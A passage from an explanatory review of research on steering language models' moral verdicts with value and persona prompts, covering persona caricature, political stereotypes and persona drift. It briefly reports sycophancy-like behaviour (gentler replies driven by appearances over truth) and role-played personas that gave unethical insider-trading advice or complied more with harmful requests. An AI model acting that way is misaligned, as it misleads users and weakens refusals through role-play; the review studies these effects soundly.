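The prompt to make someone feel good mainly raised the weight on appearances, rather than the weight on the listener's feelings. People, by contrast, gave appearances less weight when trying to be kind (0.44) than when trying to be informative (0.62). The models' phrases became gentler, as the user wanted, but the recovered weights suggest that greater weight on the listener's feelings was not the main reason. Murthy and colleagues compare this pattern to sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth. Their interpretation assumes that equations built for people also describe language models, which the team acknowledges is uncertain.

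### What "prioritize autonomy" leaves open

The prompts in the politeness study named both the goal to favour and the goal to sacrifice. The prompt "Prioritize autonomy" names only the value to favour, and it doesn't specify how much extra weight autonomy gets, which values it should outrank, or what autonomy means.

The amount matters because cases have different flip points. The flip point for autonomy was 1.08 in the care-home case. If a host takes the car keys from a drunk guest, and the products are −0.30 for autonomy and +0.90 for safety, the flip point is 3. A user with a weight of 2 on autonomy would approve of the host, and a user with a weight of 4 would not. Both could honestly say they prioritize autonomy, and the prompt doesn't distinguish between them.

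The competing values matter just as much. One user may want autonomy to outrank every other value, while another wants it to outrank family duty and honesty but count equally with safety. In the care-home case, doubling only autonomy gives −0.66, so the first user thinks the move was wrong. Doubling both autonomy and safety gives +0.06, so the second thinks it was acceptable. This may be why the clause about lower-priority values helped so much in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment.

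The word "autonomy" has several senses. Schwartz's longer list of values separates freedom of thought from freedom of action. In the father's case, autonomy could mean that he chooses where to live, or that he can manage daily life without help. A care home overrides his choice, but a good one with ramps and a lift might let him do more for himself.

It is also unclear whose autonomy should count. Schwartz's values are goals that people have for their own lives, so a prompt built from them describes a user who wants to be free. In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's examples, the user is considering a six-month residency far from neighbours and family who rely on them, and self-direction counts in favour of leaving. By the same logic, a model might advise a daughter who scores high on self-direction to move her father and take more time for herself. But someone who types "prioritize autonomy"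 when asking about her father probably wants the model to prioritize his autonomy.

Kim and colleagues compared prompts that named a broad value with prompts that named its parts, and found that the narrower wording sometimes worked better. When they told a model to reject conformity, its replies still supported conformity, with an average intensity of 4.7. When they told it to reject the two parts of conformity, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, the intensity fell to −1.7, which is mild opposition. But when they told it to reject humility, its replies supported humility more strongly if the prompt named the parts (4.0) than if it named humility itself (2.5), perhaps because the parts used, conformity and benevolence, don't together make up humility.

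For example, a user could write, "When a competent adult refuses help, give the refusal more weight than risks to that person's own health, but not more weight than risks to others." This specifies whose autonomy matters, in what sense, and against which risks, but not how much more weight the refusal should get.

### From expressed values to changed verdicts

Suppose a steered model tells the daughter that her father's independence is precious and losing it will hurt him deeply, but she should move him anyway. A rater would find autonomy strongly expressed, even if the unsteered model had given the same verdict. A reply telling her to leave him at home because handrails would make it safe enough would change the verdict without expressing much concern for autonomy.

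Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose to measure expressed values because their stated aim was not to predict or match users' decisions. But they told the model to take a clear side, and in the residency example the advice was to stay when the model was unsteered and to go in every version that used the person's values. This is only one example, so it can't show how often using a person's values changes the advice.

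*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested choices directly, using 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two language models wrote possible actions for each request, each meant to express one of Schwartz's ten values, which gave 15,000 questions with four options. Without steering, the ten models tested had nearly the same pattern of choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between any two models. Between people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' questionnaire answers about their values also predicted their choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, though the correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

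In the steering test, the team gave four of the models a value that matched one of the options. When told to pick the action that best reflects the value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average, close to the 91.3% that two experts achieved on a small sample. Accuracy fell when the prompt told the models to choose as a person who strongly holds the value. It fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% when the value was achievement.

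Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between understanding a value and acting on it. The gap is small, and models still chose the matching action most of the time. They also report that accuracy fell by up to 10% on questions a model had answered correctly under the first wording. That figure overstates the problem, because accuracy on those questions started at 100% and could only fall.

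The more serious limit is that a model gets a perfect score by always choosing the one option in each question that was written for the named value. A user who wants autonomy to count for somewhat more doesn't want it to decide every case. The test shows that models can identify which action a value favours, which is necessary for good steering, but not whether they give the value the right weight.

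*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in moral verdicts, though it used fine-tuning instead of prompts. The researchers wrote 594 first-person descriptions of Schwartz's values and trained three small models to give the lowest rating to descriptions of one target value and keep their other ratings unchanged. They then tested the models on Reddit posts that ask whether the writer was in the wrong. For each post, GPT-4o had identified the central value and the verdicts that people strongly or weakly committed to it would probably give.

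Gains measure how much probability moves toward the low-commitment verdict. A shift of 10 percentage points directly from the high-commitment verdict to the low-commitment one counts as a gain of 20. Average gains were 5.1 for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B, but they varied widely between values. Qwen had a gain of 61 for security and a loss of 3 for conformity.

All three models learned to rate unseen descriptions of conformity much lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the steering had worked.

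Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the value descriptions was affecting the results. Most descriptions of conformity were about restraint, such as following rules, while those of other values were more often about doing something. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions in more active terms, the change in verdicts went from −3.6 to +3.6 for Falcon, −2.4 to +2.8 for Llama and −3.0 to +2.0 for Qwen. Rewriting the descriptions of three other values in less active terms weakened their effect in every model. For universalism, the change in Qwen's verdicts went from +14.6 to −11.8.

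GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning, but a more active version of conformity may be a slightly different value. The result also comes from training, which changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. Still, value prompts often include a definition, and Pan and colleagues found that adding one made a prompt considerably stronger. Two users who want the same value but define it differently could therefore get different verdicts, and neither could tell from the prompt alone.

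## Persona prompts compared with the people they describe

Unlike a value prompt, a persona prompt such as "answer as a conservative" requires the model to infer a whole set of values from a label. This can change many values at once, even if the user meant to change only one. If the model infers conservatives' values incorrectly, its verdicts will misrepresent them.

### One label, five changes

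Psychologists have asked people to do the same. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, had 2,212 Americans fill in versions of a moral foundations questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Half of the questionnaire asks how relevant various concerns are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. The table shows the average ratings for that half on a six-point scale, where higher means more relevant.

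| Foundation | Actual liberals | Actual conservatives | People answering as "a typical conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 2.46 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 2.29 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 3.41 |
| Sanctity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 3.38 |

Suppose a model starts with the average liberal's profile, and a user wants it to take authority as seriously as the average conservative does, with no other change. The user types "answer as a conservative", and the model reproduces the average conservative's profile perfectly. Authority rises by the intended 0.44, but care falls by 0.57, fairness falls by 0.67, loyalty rises by 0.12 and sanctity rises by 0.69. On the measures that Chang and colleagues used for rewriting, miscalibration is zero and the side-effect score is 0.93 out of 1.

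If the model instead reproduces the stereotype in the last column, authority rises by 0.97, more than twice the requested amount, so miscalibration is 1.2. The side-effect score is still 0.93 because the other values overshoot too, but the total error grows from 1.12 to 2.50. The first model would suit a user who wanted a conservative's view, but the second would not. Neither would suit a user who only wanted more weight on authority.

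The participants were right about the direction of the differences between liberals and conservatives, but they exaggerated the size. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all did this, and liberals were the least accurate. Actual conservatives rated care as the most relevant of the five foundations, while the imagined conservative put care and fairness last. On the other half of the questionnaire, which asks about agreement with moral statements, actual conservatives scored highest on authority, but participants exaggerated this too. The sample had many people who were only slightly conservative, which could have made the stereotype look more exaggerated than it was. But the imagined conservative was also further from liberals than the participants who called themselves extremely conservative were.

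Language models learn from text written by people who hold these stereotypes, so they very likely pick up some of them.

### How to measure a caricature

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation from cognitive science. People tend to picture a group by what sets it apart from other groups, even if that trait is uncommon within the group. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but that is far more than the world average, so people associate red hair with the Irish. Similarly, people may associate authority with conservatives because it separates them from liberals, although both groups care a lot about preventing harm.

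The team had six models place the Democratic and Republican parties on scales for ten political issues, then compared the answers with the positions that party supporters reported for themselves. They measured exaggeration with a number γ:

predicted position = actual position + γ × (actual position − other party's actual position)

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.5 means the model places Republicans at 6. The average γ was 0.44 for people's guesses and 0.59 to 1.66 for the models. Parties may take stronger positions than their supporters do, which would raise γ without any stereotyping, but that applies to the human guesses too. On the moral foundations, the models' average γ was lower, from −0.33 to 0.90, and exaggeration varied a lot between foundations.

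Unlike this approach, the measure that brought the term caricature into this research doesn't need survey data about the group. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people, including an unspecified "person". They treated a reply as a caricature if it showed both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that a simple classifier can tell the persona's replies from those of the unspecified person. Exaggeration means that the reply consists mostly of what the model associates with the persona and contains little about the topic.

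To score exaggeration, the team collected two reference sets, one with a topic and no persona, and one with a persona and no topic. They used the words that distinguish the two sets to define a line between them and measured where a new reply falls on it. A reply scores 0 if it resembles an ordinary comment on the topic and 1 if it resembles what the persona writes with no topic. A conservative persona's comment about cars should score near 0 if it is mostly about engines and near 1 if it is mostly about freedom and patriotism.

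The conservative persona was among the five most exaggerated in both settings, along with the nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. This is mildly encouraging for moral cases, which are usually detailed. But the score doesn't compare the persona with real conservatives, so it can't show whether its views are more extreme than theirs. The score can also miss stereotypes, such as a happy review of a vacuum cleaner among the comments written as a woman, which had low scores.

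*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), an early comparison with real people, found that a version of GPT-3 answered the moral foundations questionnaire less like human conservatives when given a conservative prompt than when given no political prompt. This was partly because the prompted model gave too little importance to fairness.

### Political personas and the Moral Machine

*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on moral choices. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as whether the car would spare more people or fewer, the young or the elderly, pedestrians or passengers, and people of higher or lower social status.

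For each of the nine factors, a preference score from −1 to +1 gives the difference between the chances of sparing each side. If someone spares the young in 70% of the relevant dilemmas and the elderly in 30%, the score for age is +0.4. These scores are similar to recovered weights. To compare two groups, the team took the Euclidean distance between their nine scores. A distance of 0.48 could come from a difference of 0.16 on every factor, or from a difference of 0.48 on one factor and none on the others.

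Kim and colleagues gave 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, using seven pairs of opposing personas, such as old and young or religious and non-religious. The political prompt told the model "You are a conservative person" or "You are a progressive person", then told it to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities.

Among real people, conservatives and progressives made nearly the same choices, and the largest differences were by age and gender. GPT-4o's two political personas were 0.48 apart, much further than any of its other pairs. Most of that difference was on social status, where the conservative persona favoured people of higher status and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. All the human groups the team examined leaned the same way on each of the nine preferences, and real progressives tended to spare people of higher status, the opposite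 of GPT-4o's progressive persona.

The same data allow a rough version of Wu and Bodhwani's check on whether a prompt brings the model closer to the group it names. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 from the average of all respondents. The conservative persona was 0.90 from real conservatives, and the progressive persona was 1.16 from real progressives. Since the two human groups hardly differ, both prompts seem to have moved the model away from its target. However, six of GPT-4o's 14 personas and 13 of GPT-3.5's were closer to their groups than the same model without a persona was to the average of all respondents. Much of the distance was already there without a persona, so getting the persona right would not have been enough to remove it.

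The study may overstate the problem. Many human respondents placed themselves near the middle of the political scale, so the human groups may have held milder views than the prompt labels implied. The study also used only one prompt template and simple two-way labels. When prompted as a conservative, Llama 2 gave a usable answer to only 7% of the dilemmas, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, so Llama 2's political results are weak evidence.

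Crash dilemmas are also an odd choice for studying political disagreement. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 everyday relationship conflicts from Reddit, chosen because people disagreed about who was to blame. Four models judged them under 500 personas. Each persona combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, so the effect of politics can be separated from that of the other traits.

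Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Conservative personas gave more importance to loyalty, authority and sanctity together, and liberal personas did the same for care and fairness. These are the same combined changes as in the worked example, but they may come partly from the wording, since two of the four ideology labels contained the word "authoritarian".

Verdicts changed less. The models rated blame from 1 (the writer) to 5 (the other people). GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, and its average stayed below 3 for every kind of persona, although the team had picked dilemmas on which the human average was 3. Authoritarian-right personas were the harshest on the writer and libertarian-left ones the most lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also kept blaming the writer. Liu and colleagues compared these patterns with general findings from psychology, not with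 verdicts from real conservatives and liberals on the same dilemmas. Their study therefore shows that values shift together, but not whether they shift by the right amount.

### Which parts of a persona cause the exaggeration

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model more information about a person than a bare label can make stereotyping worse. The researchers picked 1,186 people who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election on X and had six models reply to the same posts each person had replied to. The models received only a score for the person's political leaning in one condition, and the person's username, bio and 30 of their tweets in the other.

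When the models had a person's tweets, their replies matched that person's politics more often. For Republican-leaning users, the share of DeepSeek's replies that leaned Republican rose from about 45% to 95%. But many of the portrayals became more consistently partisan than real people are. For users with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The models also overused partisan symbols. In DeepSeek's tweets, the rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often as in real ones, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. About 5% of the real replies were toxic, and the Gemini models exceeded that rate when they had the tweets. These problems affected portrayals of both sides, but the models caricatured right-leaning users more.

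The tweets came from a collection about the election, so the extra information was mostly more politics. A person who read only those tweets might form a similarly lopsided picture of whoever wrote them. The study measured style and political leaning, not moral verdicts. It supports the idea that models amplify whatever stands out in a description, but it doesn't show how much this would change a judgment about the father's care home.

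Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, removed statements from personas to find out which ones caused the problem. They built each persona from one person's answers to a national election survey. A typical one listed age, income and hobbies, then said that the person was a strong Democrat, had voted for Joe Biden, loved scientists and hated Donald Trump. The team first removed the love and hate statements, then the party label, then the vote. The shortest version still included a statement such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal".

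| Statements removed | Warmth toward own party over the other | Traits given to each party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points more partisan than the survey | Good traits for own side, bad traits for the other, almost without exception |
| Love and hate | Matches the survey | Almost no change |
| Love, hate and party | Less partisan than the survey | Less one-sided |

Under the full persona, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and simulated Republicans described Democrats the same way. Removing the party label also made the personas more willing to follow people from the other party. With both the party label and the vote removed, 46% of simulated Democrats and 22% of simulated Republicans said they would follow someone from the other party. In one study of real Twitter users who followed politicians, the figures were 33% and 20%. No version of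 the persona matched all the human data. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but the pattern was similar in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. Surveys record a position on every question but often not how much the person cares about it, so the weight of each attitude is left to the model. Someone who dislikes the other party but rarely thinks about politics becomes a persona with "You hate" in every prompt. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" didn't make the personas any less political, so adding harmless facts to the description probably won't help.

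### What a persona changes inside the model

A conservative and a liberal might differ in what a value means to them as well as in how much weight they give it. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that persona prompts change how concepts relate to each other inside the model. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B for 9,493 common words, with prompts such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They used pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or soft and hard, to define 33 directions in that activity, and measured where each word fell along them.

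Without a persona, a word's position between liberal and conservative was almost unrelated to its position between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02). Words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side with the liberal persona (0.75), as did words on the conservative side with the conservative persona (0.79). Less obvious relations changed too, such as "hard" moving closer to "good", "strong" and "certain" under the conservative persona. The changes were similar in all eight models tested.

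These changes also affected judgments of right and wrong. The team trained classifiers to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable acts using the model's internal activity. The training examples were all uncontroversial, and the model was given no persona. The team then applied the classifiers to controversial acts on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. For acts that conservatives usually endorse, the median predicted probability that the act was acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the classifier. On ordinary acts, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick, the classifiers stayed accurate under both personas.

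A persona can therefore change the relevance and valence scores in a weighted sum, as well as the weights. This is a disadvantage for a user who wants to adjust only one value, but it may be what a user needs to learn how a group sees a case. Groups can disagree about what a value implies, as liberals and conservatives seemed to in Kaleido's fugitive example.

This knowledge may come from unrepresentative sources, though. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the changes resembled the differences between simple word models trained on liberal and on conservative text, with an average correlation of 0.64. That text came from partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails. People who write campaign emails are unlikely to sound like the average voter, so a model could have learned real conservative ideas from unusually fierce conservatives.

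### When personas match people well

Personas can also bring in considerations that a fixed list of values, such as safety, autonomy, family duty and honesty, leaves out. Suppose the daughter with the frail father asks for the view of a devout Catholic from a small village. The model might mention the commandment to honour one's parents, the parishioners who could look in on her father during the day, or what it would mean to him to leave the church where he was married. A user might find this answer more helpful than a more precisely weighted one.

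There is also some evidence that models reproduce the links between people's moral and political views. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) compared models that endorsed or rejected a moral outlook, such as utilitarianism, with people who did the same. The political differences between endorsing and rejecting an outlook ran in similar directions for models and people, though the human groups had only 30 members each.

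Personas with a life story provide stronger evidence. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, generated about 40,000 backstories as interviews, using open questions from an oral history project about American lives. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or became nonsensical. The team used base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, because assistant training tends to make a model's answers more alike. They then matched backstories to the demographics of real survey respondents and gave the models the same survey questions.

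One survey asked Democrats and Republicans how moral, intelligent, hard-working and open-minded the members of each party are. The gap in the table is the difference between how a party's own members rate it and how the other side rates it. The effect size divides that gap by the spread of the answers, so it is too high when the simulated people's answers vary too little.

| Respondents | Gap, Democrats | Gap, Republicans | Effect size, Democrats | Effect size, Republicans |
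|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 2.26 |
| Mistral Small with a short demographic description | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small with interview backstories | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o with expert notes on each backstory | 1.26 | 1.49 | 3.63 | 3.76 |

The backstories came much closer to real people than the short descriptions did, but they still understated the hostility between the parties. The short descriptions made Democrats and Republicans too similar, which is the opposite of the error made by the political personas in the Moral Machine study. Base models are not specifically trained to follow instructions, so "You are a Republican" may have had little effect on them.

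GPT-4o came closest on the size of the gap, but its answers were far too uniform. Judging from the figures, its answers for Democrats had less than half the spread of real people's answers. An operator who checked only the averages would have picked GPT-4o and missed this uniformity, which is half of the caricature problem.

Kang and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers, and backstories usually did best again. With Mistral Small, replacing the short description with a backstory cut the distance between simulated and real answers from 0.154 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.156 to 0.136 for Republicans. Most of the models matched Republicans less closely. On another survey, about how each party thinks the other sees it, longer backstories matched real answers better, and screening out contradictions reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

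Interviews with real people may work better still. *Anamnesis* (2026), which offers researchers a ready-made pool of 34,907 narrative personas, describes earlier work in which simulated people based on two-hour interviews reproduced survey answers with high fidelity. But these interviews are expensive, and someone who only wants a second opinion about her father won't spend two hours on one.

Other studies of detailed personas have produced conflicting results. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that the more detailed and realistic the profile, the closer the simulated personalities came to human norms. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found no clear overall gain from personas with several attributes. They compared two open chat models with US survey data on more than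 70,000 respondent-question pairs, and the personas made the match significantly worse in many cases.

The kind of detail probably explains some of this. A list of attributes gives the model more labels to base stereotypes on, and 30 political tweets give it more political content to exaggerate. A long interview shows how a person's work, family and beliefs fit together and gives some idea of what matters to them. But the studies also differ in their models, questions and measures, and nobody has tested all these kinds of persona on the same moral cases. Backstories have succeeded at matching survey answers across a population, and it's unclear whether they would also improve verdicts on dilemmas.

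### Group averages hide differences too

A group's measured weights avoid the stereotype in the label, but a single set of weights still represents every member by the group's average. In the questionnaire data from Graham and colleagues, conservatives rated authority 0.44 points higher than liberals on average, with a standard deviation of 0.77 among conservatives and 0.84 among liberals. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liberal would rate authority higher than a randomly chosen conservative about 35% of the time.

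This can matter a lot in close cases. In the care-home example, the daughter's act is wrong if the weight on autonomy exceeds the weight on safety by more than about 0.08. Suppose conservatives weight the two equally on average, but the difference between the weights is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the average profile, the act is acceptable every time, but about 43% of these conservatives would call it wrong.

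An operator could fix this by running the formula once for each of many real members' profiles and reporting how the verdicts split. This takes little computation once the scores exist, and it resembles the way Russo and colleagues sampled value profiles for their prompts. But it requires each person's full set of weights, because separate averages and spreads don't show how the weights are correlated. Someone who cares unusually strongly about authority may also care more than average about loyalty, and drawing the two weights independently would produce conservative profiles that don't match real people.

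## Tests of whether a prompted perspective lasts

In most of the persona studies so far, the model gave its judgment soon after receiving the persona, but real conversations are often longer. The daughter with the frail father might ask a model to answer as a devout Catholic, spend an hour on care-home fees and medication, and only then ask whether she may break her promise to him. If the persona no longer affects the model's answers by then, she will get its usual verdict and think it comes from the perspective she chose.

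Persona drift is a model's gradual return from a prompted persona toward its default behaviour. Researchers have measured it well for tone and personality, but less well for values. No study seems to have measured it for verdicts on moral cases.

### Sarcasm and coldness over 100 turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) ran a controlled test of style in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They had a model write 100 user messages for each of 100 conversations about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They sent the same messages to three models under three conditions: no persona, a sarcastic adviser, and a cold, machine-like adviser. A judging model, calibrated on human ratings, scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 for harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and human-likeness.

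The user's messages were always the same, so the team could compare each reply with the same model's reply at the same point without a persona. If the sarcastic reply scores 5 for inappropriate communication and the default reply scores 1, the distance is 4. The table averages these distances over the three hostile qualities for the sarcastic persona, and over empathy and human-likeness for the cold one.

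| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

The gap between sarcastic and default replies shrank by about 60% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini but only 4% in Gemini, so a persona doesn't always fade over a long conversation. The gap between cold and default replies shrank in all three models, by 15% to 28%, partly because the default replies changed too. DeepSeek's cold replies became 0.82 points warmer and more human-like over 100 turns, but the gap shrank by 1.15 points, so its default replies must have become somewhat cooler.

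Drift was faster on serious topics. The sarcastic persona's distance fell by 1.55 in finance, medicine and mental health, compared with 0.67 in entertainment. The team trimmed old messages from long conversations, which may have added to the drift by removing the model's early examples of the persona.

How long a persona lasts also depends on the kind of conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at several points and asked the same test questions after each cut. The characters faded faster when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed the character. Answers to a personality test moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the model with no persona. All the conversations fit within the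 models' limits on text length, so the models could still read the persona prompt.

These results are about style and personality. The most relevant to morality are those on how the models handled harmful requests. Models playing a character at first complied with these requests more often than the default, then became more like the default as the conversation went on.

### What models return to

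*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the default character itself. A base model can continue a story as a pirate or a judge, and its developers then train it to act as one character, a helpful assistant. To find that character inside three open models, the researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers, and averaged the numbers for each role. These averages gave each role a position, with similar roles close together.

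The roles differed most along a line with ghosts, bards and hermits toward one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts toward the other. The models' default behaviour was close to the consultant end. The assistant axis is the direction from the average role to this default, and a reply's position on it shows how far the model has moved from its trained character. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to that character.

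In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B was told to play a broker who arranges insider trading. Its position moved far from the assistant persona, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's position moved back. When the user next asked for something harmful, the model refused in half of the reruns.

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the assistant, the opposite of its meaning here. They found this movement mainly when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness, while coding and how-to questions kept it near the default. How far a reply was from the default depended mostly on the user's latest message. Practical questions may therefore cause some of the apparent fading of a prompted perspective over time. The Catholic adviser's perspective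 might weaken during the daughter's hour of questions about fees and partly recover when she asks about her father's faith, though nobody has tested this.

The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona, not its moral outlook. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved a model about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So if a model given a conservative persona moved back toward the default, the axis wouldn't show how much weight it still gave to authority. The three models were also well behind the best available and answered without reasoning first.

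A model's default behaviour can also override a prompt from the first reply. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* that models ignore some instructions because training has given them a strong habit of being helpful and knowledgeable. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 91% of school maths problems when told to act as a weak student, and 92.5% when told to act as a strong one. The strength of this habit varies between models. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 19% as a weak student and 89% as a strong one. Models may similarly resist a request to care less about kindness, which would fit the weak response of Phi-4 and Claude 4 to prompts that rejected a value. But this habit is only one cause of poor steering, and it can't explain political personas that exaggerate a group's views.

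### Values that fade and values that never appear

An early study of values, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), had 21 models play characters, chat briefly about an unrelated topic such as chess or grammar, and then fill in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. It checked whether the characters still ranked in the same order on each value when the topic changed. If Gandalf valued tradition more than another character after a chat about chess, he should still do so after a joke. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed. The best model reached 0.43 with Tolkien's characters and 0.5 with real people, and longer conversations lowered the correlation. The models tested are now very old.

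Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a value prompt over a long conversation. They told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, in the first message only, to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence. They then asked 100 questionnaire items in random order, and repeated the procedure 50 times for each instruction. The answers drifted toward neutral under both instructions, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject benevolence. As in their other experiments, they measured the values the models expressed rather than their moral verdicts.

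Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found much less drift and a bigger problem at the start. They built about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Each persona took part in about six conversations on topics such as retail unions and the retirement age, and a judging model inferred its values from what it wrote.

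| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

If this pattern is general, a model that shows the wrong values late in a conversation may never have had the right ones. Both columns may exaggerate the contrast, though. Someone's views on water limits for farmers may not reveal whether they are traditional or secular, so some of the failures at the start could be errors by the judge. The drift measure compares the first two conversations with a history that includes those same two, which hides some of the change. The personas also carried a summary of earlier discussions into each new one, which may have worked as a reminder.

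Removing the demographic details and leaving only the values raised GPT-4o's initial success to 71% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 68.3%. This supports stating values directly, without a biography. However, the second test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, so a different mix of profiles could explain part of the gain.

### The same moral question again, and new questions

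Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, did test moral answers, but in separate short exchanges. They gave 15 models 100 personas and the 30 items of the moral foundations questionnaire, which models rate from 0 to 5. They asked each item ten times per persona and calculated two measures:

- robustness = 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings
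- susceptibility = the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on an item, averaged over all the items

Robustness therefore shows whether a persona gives the same answer each time, and susceptibility shows how much the answer depends on the persona.

The Claude models were by far the most robust, followed by the Gemini and GPT models, with the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, while DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast were all near 3.3. Model family explained 96% of the variation in robustness on a logarithmic scale, and Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04, with Gemini 2.5 Flash highest, and had no clear link to family.

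The 33-fold gap in robustness makes the least robust models look worse than they are. A robustness of 3.3 means that repeated ratings typically varied by 0.3 points on the six-point scale, well below the variation between personas. The choice of persona therefore still affected ratings more than chance did, at least at the low randomness setting the team used. A model could score high on both measures by repeating a crude stereotype of each persona every time. Robustness also doesn't measure drift over a conversation, because every item came in a fresh exchange.

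A lasting perspective should also apply to questions that the prompt's writer didn't test. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using 57 attributes, such as gender and risk tolerance, in questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. They measured an attribute's effect as the change in the log odds of choosing answer A over answer B. If a persona with high risk tolerance picks A 80% of the time and one with low risk tolerance picks it 50% of the time, the log odds are 1.39 and 0, so the effect is 1.39.

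They compared these effects before and after assistant training in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A gain is the number by which training multiplies an effect. For example, if the effect of risk tolerance rises from 0.70 to 1.39, its gain is about 2. The team estimated gains from 181 questions and used those gains to predict the effects on 45 new questions. They scored the predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that the attributes have no effect.

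Giving each attribute its own gain for each kind of question, instead of one gain for everything, improved predictions by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5. It made almost no difference in Llama 3.1 (0.07) or OLMo-2 (−0.02). So some of the pattern carries over to new questions, but the improvement is small. Each prediction also started from the attribute's measured effect on the untrained model's answer to the same new question, which made the test easier.

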